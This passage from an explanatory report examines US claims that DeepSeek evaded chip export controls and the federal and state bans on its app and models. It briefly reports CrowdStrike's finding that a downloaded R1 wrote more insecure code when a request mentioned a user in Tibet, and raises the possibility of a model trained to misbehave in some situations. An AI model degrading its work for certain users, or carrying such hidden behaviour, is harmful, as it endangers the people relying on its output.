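In January 2026 Moolenaar made a different complaint, based on documents Nvidia had given the committee. He wrote to Lutnick that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. He cited an internal Nvidia document that gave the same figure as DeepSeek's paper, 2.788 million H800 hours, but this is weak corroboration because Nvidia may have copied the figure from the paper. Moolenaar acknowledged that there had been no public sign at the time that China's military used DeepSeek's technology, and that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary customer. Helping a customer use legally bought chips more efficiently was not an export violation, though it worked against the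 purpose of the controls.

### The Singapore case

The committee's most specific allegation of smuggling is wrong as written. It stated that Singapore had charged three people "in connection with the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek", but the charges were for fraud. According to the police statement quoted by Fortune (2025), one man was accused of deceiving a server supplier and the other two of conspiring to commit fraud. The committee's footnote cites a Reuters article whose headline said the media had made the link to Nvidia's chips.

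Six weeks before the House report, K Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, explained the case to reporters (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). The American companies Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Investigators suspected that somebody had lied about the final destination. They thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips subject to American controls, but did not know where the servers had gone after Malaysia.

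Shanmugam mentioned speculation that the case involved evasion of US export controls and said, "This case is unrelated." Since he also said that the servers might contain controlled chips, he seems to have meant that Singapore was enforcing its own laws on its own initiative. *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reported that he called the case unrelated to the DeepSeek allegations, which is a stronger claim than he made. When a journalist asked whether any chips had reached DeepSeek, he declined to speculate and said he would share that information at an appropriate time if the authorities had it.

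The committee also pointed out that the arrests came soon after its leaders wrote a letter about smuggling through Singapore. Shanmugam said the investigation began with an anonymous tip and that the United States had made no request.

The committee also found a gap in Nvidia's accounts suspicious. Customers in Singapore accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but deliveries there accounted for less than 2% (under 1%, according to a Singaporean minister). Most of the gap exists because many large Western companies buy through offices in Singapore but have the chips delivered elsewhere, as the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025) explains, citing Nvidia. For example, if an American cloud company's Singapore subsidiary orders chips for a data centre in Texas, Nvidia records the revenue under Singapore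 even though the chips are not shipped there. Nvidia also told the ministry that it had no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore.

This doesn't rule out smuggling, but the gap is a poor way to detect it. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) pointed out that Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers. The server makers then find their own buyers. So when a Singapore company bought servers from Dell, Nvidia had probably recorded the chip sale under Dell's billing address.

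The case is still open. Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and four companies, three of them in a group called Aperia. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 Aperia executives told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the final user of servers it actually planned to pass on. In November prosecutors charged a fifth person over 917 servers that two other companies had bought from Aperia, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight chips, as AI servers commonly do, they would contain about 7,300 in total, a substantial supply for any Chinese developer. The reported charges don't link any servers to DeepSeek.

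Singapore blames part of the delay on limited American cooperation. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says that Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent, and that the US Justice Department and the FBI had given little help despite several requests since September 2025. That document concerns a related investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. In both cases, Singapore can establish that somebody lied on a form but needs foreign records to establish where the servers ended up.

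### What American officials have claimed

Howard Lutnick accused DeepSeek of evading the controls in January 2025, at the Senate hearing on his nomination as Commerce Secretary. He said DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia's chips and "they found their ways around". He offered no evidence, and his words could equally describe buying H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had designed to get around the rules legally. Within days, news organisations reported that the Commerce Department was looking into whether DeepSeek had used banned chips, and that officials were examining whether it had bought chips through third parties in Singapore. Nearly two years later, the department has announced no finding, penalty or charge against the company.

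The State Department official who in June 2025 accused DeepSeek of helping China's military also told Reuters that the company had large numbers of H100s, had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls, and was seeking remote access to American chips in data centres there. Using a shell company to import banned chips would clearly be illegal, but the legality of renting chips abroad was much less clear at the time.

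A later and more serious claim concerns Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using Blackwells that smugglers had installed in data centres outside China, then dismantled and shipped in. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such a scheme and thought it far-fetched, but would pursue any tip. In February 2026 a senior administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

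The United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell those chips to China, so if they were there, they had arrived illegally. Unlike the mixed list of 60,000, this claim is hard to explain innocently. But it comes from anonymous sources, and the official did not explain how Washington knew. It also concerns a model released more than a year after R1, the model that first alarmed Washington, so it does not show that DeepSeek needed smuggled chips for R1.

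### The Entity List and rented chips

In 2025 a committee of several government departments approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The administration then held off on listing them, according to a June 2026 Reuters report cited in Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). Reuters also reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. China's Foreign Ministry responded by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

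BIS resumed adding companies to the Entity List in November 2026, but DeepSeek was not among them and does not appear to have been added since. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) names seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, without stating that any had done so. The government can therefore list a company without proving a violation, and the committee's approval of listing DeepSeek is not a finding that it smuggled anything.

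A listing might also have less effect than its supporters hope. Nvidia already needs a licence to sell DeepSeek its advanced chips. Listing DeepSeek would extend that requirement to ordinary American goods and software, and BIS would probably refuse most applications. But smugglers who already ignore the rules would have little reason to stop.

The new rule on remote access could affect DeepSeek more. BIS released it in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points on BIS's scale of computing power, which comes to about 760 H100s. The cluster DeepSeek used to train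 V3 would score about 32 million, so DeepSeek could no longer rent one like it from a data centre that had bought its chips under the new rule, unless the exporter had a licence. The 512 chips used for R1 would score about 8 million, below the threshold.

Data centres that were already selling this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also covers the route in the Singapore case by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

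The Select Committee on the CCP had recommended controls on remote access in *DeepSeek Unmasked*. In its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". If "loophole" is accurate, DeepSeek's alleged access to H100s abroad was legal until November 2026. BIS took a stricter view of earlier arrangements in which Chinese companies used chips remotely, though Morrison Foerster describes the bureau's assertions about their legal status as "contestable". If the bureau is right, some of DeepSeek's alleged access may have involved a violation even though no chip was smuggled into China.

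The rule apparently did not originate in the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This fits Reuters' account, in which the department was reluctant to act against Chinese companies.

DeepSeek has been moving some of its work to Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems, so it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. By December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash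 model. American controls can do little to stop DeepSeek from answering users' questions on Huawei's chips, but they still matter for training, because DeepSeek has not shown publicly that it can train a model without Nvidia's chips.

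## Where is DeepSeek banned in American government, and what do the bans cover?

By December 2026 nearly the whole federal executive branch was under orders to keep DeepSeek off its computers, and at least eight states had banned it from equipment they own. The early bans mainly targeted the app, but an order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), made public in October 2026, also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. No American law stops private individuals or ordinary businesses from using the app or the models.

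### The first bans

The Navy acted first, emailing its personnel on 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release, to tell them not to use DeepSeek for work or personal tasks. The Pentagon began blocking the chatbot a few days later, after some employees had already used it on work computers. NASA followed on 31 January. Texas became the first state with a ban the same day, when Governor Greg Abbott barred DeepSeek, two Chinese social media apps and several share-trading apps from government devices.

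New York issued its ban on 10 February, and Virginia followed a day later. In March several bureaus of the Commerce Department told staff to keep DeepSeek off government equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*. South Dakota, Oklahoma, Alabama and Tennessee also issued bans that month. In most of these states the governor or a state agency imposed the ban, but Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) noted that legislators led the effort in Georgia and Kansas. The Kansas bill became law in April. There seems to be no official count of the states with bans, and some may block the app without a published order.

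The Navy, NASA and Texas all acted before NowSecure published its tests of the iPhone app and before anyone reported the China Mobile code. They had little evidence of risk except that the company was Chinese and, according to its privacy policy, stored data in China. That was probably enough to justify a ban on government computers, since few officials needed the chatbot and banning it caused almost no disruption.

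### What a device ban forbids

Virginia's Executive Order 46, which Governor Glenn Youngkin signed on 11 February 2025, bans the use of DeepSeek. It applies to all executive offices, secretariat offices and executive branch agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, so it does not cover the legislature, the courts or local governments.

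Inside Global Tech lists three prohibitions. Employees and contract employees of state agencies may not download or use DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices. People and companies with state contracts may not do so on equipment the state owns or leases. Nobody may do so over a wireless network the state owns, operates or maintains.

The network rule covers the most people because it applies to visitors too. A visitor who opens the app on a state office's Wi-Fi breaks the order, but can switch to mobile data and keep using it. A state employee can use DeepSeek at home on a personal phone. A device ban protects information only while people keep it on the government's own equipment and networks. A consultant working on a personal laptop and a private connection could still send a state document to DeepSeek's servers by pasting it into the app, unless a contract or another rule forbade it.

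Youngkin's order cited the risk that the Chinese government could obtain user data. It also mentioned studies that found unencrypted transmissions, vulnerability to jailbreaking and a failure to block harmful prompts. The last two are weak reasons for a device ban. They mostly matter when a user wants the model to do something harmful, and a state employee with that aim could use another computer.

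### The bills in Congress

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, announced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act on 6 February 2025. They modelled it on the 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal devices. PYMNTS reports that they cited research linking DeepSeek's code directly to the Chinese Communist Party. That description overstates the research, which found links to China Mobile on DeepSeek's login page.

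In early March the two congressmen wrote to the governors of every state except Texas, New York and Virginia, and to the mayor of Washington, D.C., urging them to ban the app from government devices. A few days later 21 state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, asked Congress to pass the bill.

The Senate version, S. 765, would give the White House budget office 60 days after the bill becomes law to write standards requiring executive agencies to remove the DeepSeek app, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The bill also covers any successor from High-Flyer "or an entity owned by High Flyer". DeepSeek's lawyers could argue that this wording doesn't cover a successor under another name, because High-Flyer, a hedge fund, is not DeepSeek's registered majority owner. The current app is covered by name.

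The No Adversarial AI Act, which Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced in the House on 25 June 2025, is much broader. It would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China and other foreign adversaries, and would have a federal council keep a list of such products. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* mentions exceptions for research and counterterrorism. An exception would need approval from Congress and the budget office, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

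None of these bills appears to have become law. Any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

In the annual defence act, which President Trump signed in December 2025, Congress required intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their national security systems, the computers used for intelligence work, military command, weapons and classified information. It also required the Pentagon to exclude and remove AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer. The main remaining gap in the federal government was the ordinary computers of civilian agencies, where individual departments had set their own rules.

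### The Homeland Security order

DHS closed most of that gap with Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, issued it on 24 July 2026, but the public learned of it only in October. According to the Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026), the government filed the notice for public inspection on 19 October. The Federal Register published it the next day as document 2026-21447.

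The order's legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which created a council of federal agencies to decide whether a supplier or product endangers national security. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that anyone inside or outside government can refer a product to the council, which reviews public and non-public information and makes a recommendation. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

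The DHS order does not apply to national security systems or to systems holding compartmented intelligence, the most closely guarded kind. The 2018 law gives the other two officials authority over those systems, so the exemption doesn't mean that DHS thought DeepSeek was safe to use on them.

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what agencies must do. They must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and take those companies' products off approved lists and online purchasing sites. They must also remove DeepSeek's products, and third-party products built on them, from their systems "immediately after the issuance of the Order, or seek an Exception". The order encourages agencies to monitor network traffic, log more activity and flag anything unusual until they finish.

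An agency has 60 days to ask for an exception in writing. It must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to an essential function, and describe any other safeguards it could use. CISA, which is part of DHS, approves or rejects each request. The notice doesn't give a start date for the 60 days. Counted from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order's publication; counted from publication, they end on 19 December. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but a contractor whose product depended on DeepSeek might have heard of it too late to ask its agency to apply.

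The federal order banning DeepSeek covers 102 agencies, including the Treasury and the departments of State, Justice and Agriculture, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The article adds that no public disclosure showed any federal agency running DeepSeek in its operational systems before the order. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the order also covers contractors and subcontractors. It may therefore affect companies that sell software to the government more than the agencies themselves.

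#### The reasons DHS gave

Most of the order's reasons concern the app and website. The first is the Chinese authorities' legal power over servers in China. Opening an account also gives the company personal information and may let it track users. Prompts from officials or vendors could carry sensitive data to China, and DHS wrote that this "could produce actionable intelligence on US persons and/or government programs". Bot Mutiny reports that the footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a report by a House select committee and NowSecure's analysis. The published part of the case therefore relies largely on evidence that had been public since early 2025, though the council may also have seen secret material.

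The DHS order calls DeepSeek "a foreign, privately-owned company", although members of Congress had spent eighteen months describing it as an arm of the Communist Party. DHS evidently did not need that claim, because its argument rests on Chinese law and holds regardless of who owns the company. "Privately-owned" was slightly out of date by July, because a national AI fund had bought a small stake in DeepSeek in June.

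DHS wrote less about the models, saying that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The weights are unlikely to contain malware in the usual sense because they are essentially long lists of numbers, but a download can also include program code that someone should check. A more likely danger is that a model behaves badly in some situations, either by accident or because someone trained it to.

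#### Products built on DeepSeek

The most uncertain part of the order is its coverage of "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which the published accounts do not define. The phrase surely covers a help-desk chatbot that runs V4 on a server in Virginia, and probably covers a model that an American company made by retraining R1. It is much less clear whether it covers an accounting program whose developers used DeepSeek to write some of the code, or an American model trained partly on text that R1 generated. On the broadest reading, few software companies could be certain that they complied.

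Even under a narrow reading, agencies may struggle to find the DeepSeek software they have to remove. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, called third-party products a major tracking challenge. Network monitoring will not find a copy that sends no data to Hangzhou, so an agency would have to ask its suppliers, who would have to ask their own suppliers.

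#### The replies

Mao Ning of China's Foreign Ministry said on 20 October that the country opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' legitimate rights. She did not address the order's point about Chinese law. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) attributes her words to the company in its headline, but the article reports that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

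### Which risks the bans reduce

The bans make sense for the hosted app. If officials cannot open it on a work computer, they cannot send DeepSeek the contents of that computer, and the app's poor encryption no longer matters there. The bans' main weakness, as in Virginia's order, is that staff can still use the app on their own phones.

The argument about data does not apply to a copy of the model on an American server. The Dispute Index notes that the DHS order is broader than its discussion of hosted services. The Commerce Department's actions illustrate the difference between hosted services and downloaded copies. Its bureaus banned DeepSeek from government equipment in March 2025, and six months later its own testers at CAISI published results from downloaded copies.

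Those results, on hijacking and built-in censorship, are a better reason to ban the open-weight models than the one DHS gave. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that when it asked a downloaded copy of R1 to write programs, about 19% of the answers contained serious vulnerabilities. The share rose to about 27% when the request mentioned that the program was for a user in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended it. Either way, an agency would have good reason not to use such a model to write its software.

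But these are faults of particular models, and tests can show whether a newer model shares them. CAISI's published evaluation of V4 did not include such tests. Requiring every model to pass security tests before an agency installs it would address the problem more directly, and would also screen out insecure models from other countries.

The DHS order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. An agency that removes V4 could replace it with Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi without breaking the order, although both companies are subject to the same Chinese laws as DeepSeek. The No Adversarial AI Act would cover all three companies.

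### Private use and the case against wider bans

The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the DHS order leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed restricting them in January 2025, with a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China. The bill did not become law, but read literally, it could have made downloading R1 a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

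Companies have also set their own restrictions. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app because of the risks of data going to China and of propaganda. Microsoft was then offering R1 to customers on its own cloud, which avoided sending their data to China, but it still had to worry about propaganda in the model's answers.

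On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee released a joint report on business use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that these models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The examples are of companies that use Chinese models, not necessarily DeepSeek's.

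The chairmen compared the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to provide about $5 billion to replace it. The comparison is a useful warning about dependence, but it exaggerates how hard a model is to remove. A carrier has to send people up towers to replace a radio, while a software company can often switch models by changing a few settings and repeating its tests, though it will have more work if it has retrained the old model on its own data. Finding the model in other people's products is harder, which is why one group of the report's recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running".

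Even these chairmen recommended barring Chinese models only from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and did not ask for a general ban on private use. Their first recommendation was to build an American alternative. Their own findings explain this caution. They attributed the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the best, and conceded that the United States had no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance the market wanted.

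That concession is also the best argument against extending the bans to business. A startup forbidden to use DeepSeek's weights would have to pay more for an American company's service or accept a weaker model. If it already ran the weights on its own machines, the ban would not make its data any safer, and it might lose some privacy by sending its prompts to an outside supplier instead. Supporters of a ban can reply that a single company has no reason to consider the harm to the country if thousands of others also use DeepSeek. This is a fair reason to keep the models out of power stations and telephone networks, but a less persuasive reason to forbid a firm from sorting customer complaints with one.

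Beijing could also limit American access to DeepSeek's models. Chan reported that in October 2026 Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models. If the final rules cover published weights, American companies may be unable to get DeepSeek's next model even if Washington allows them to use it, though the models they have already downloaded will keep working.
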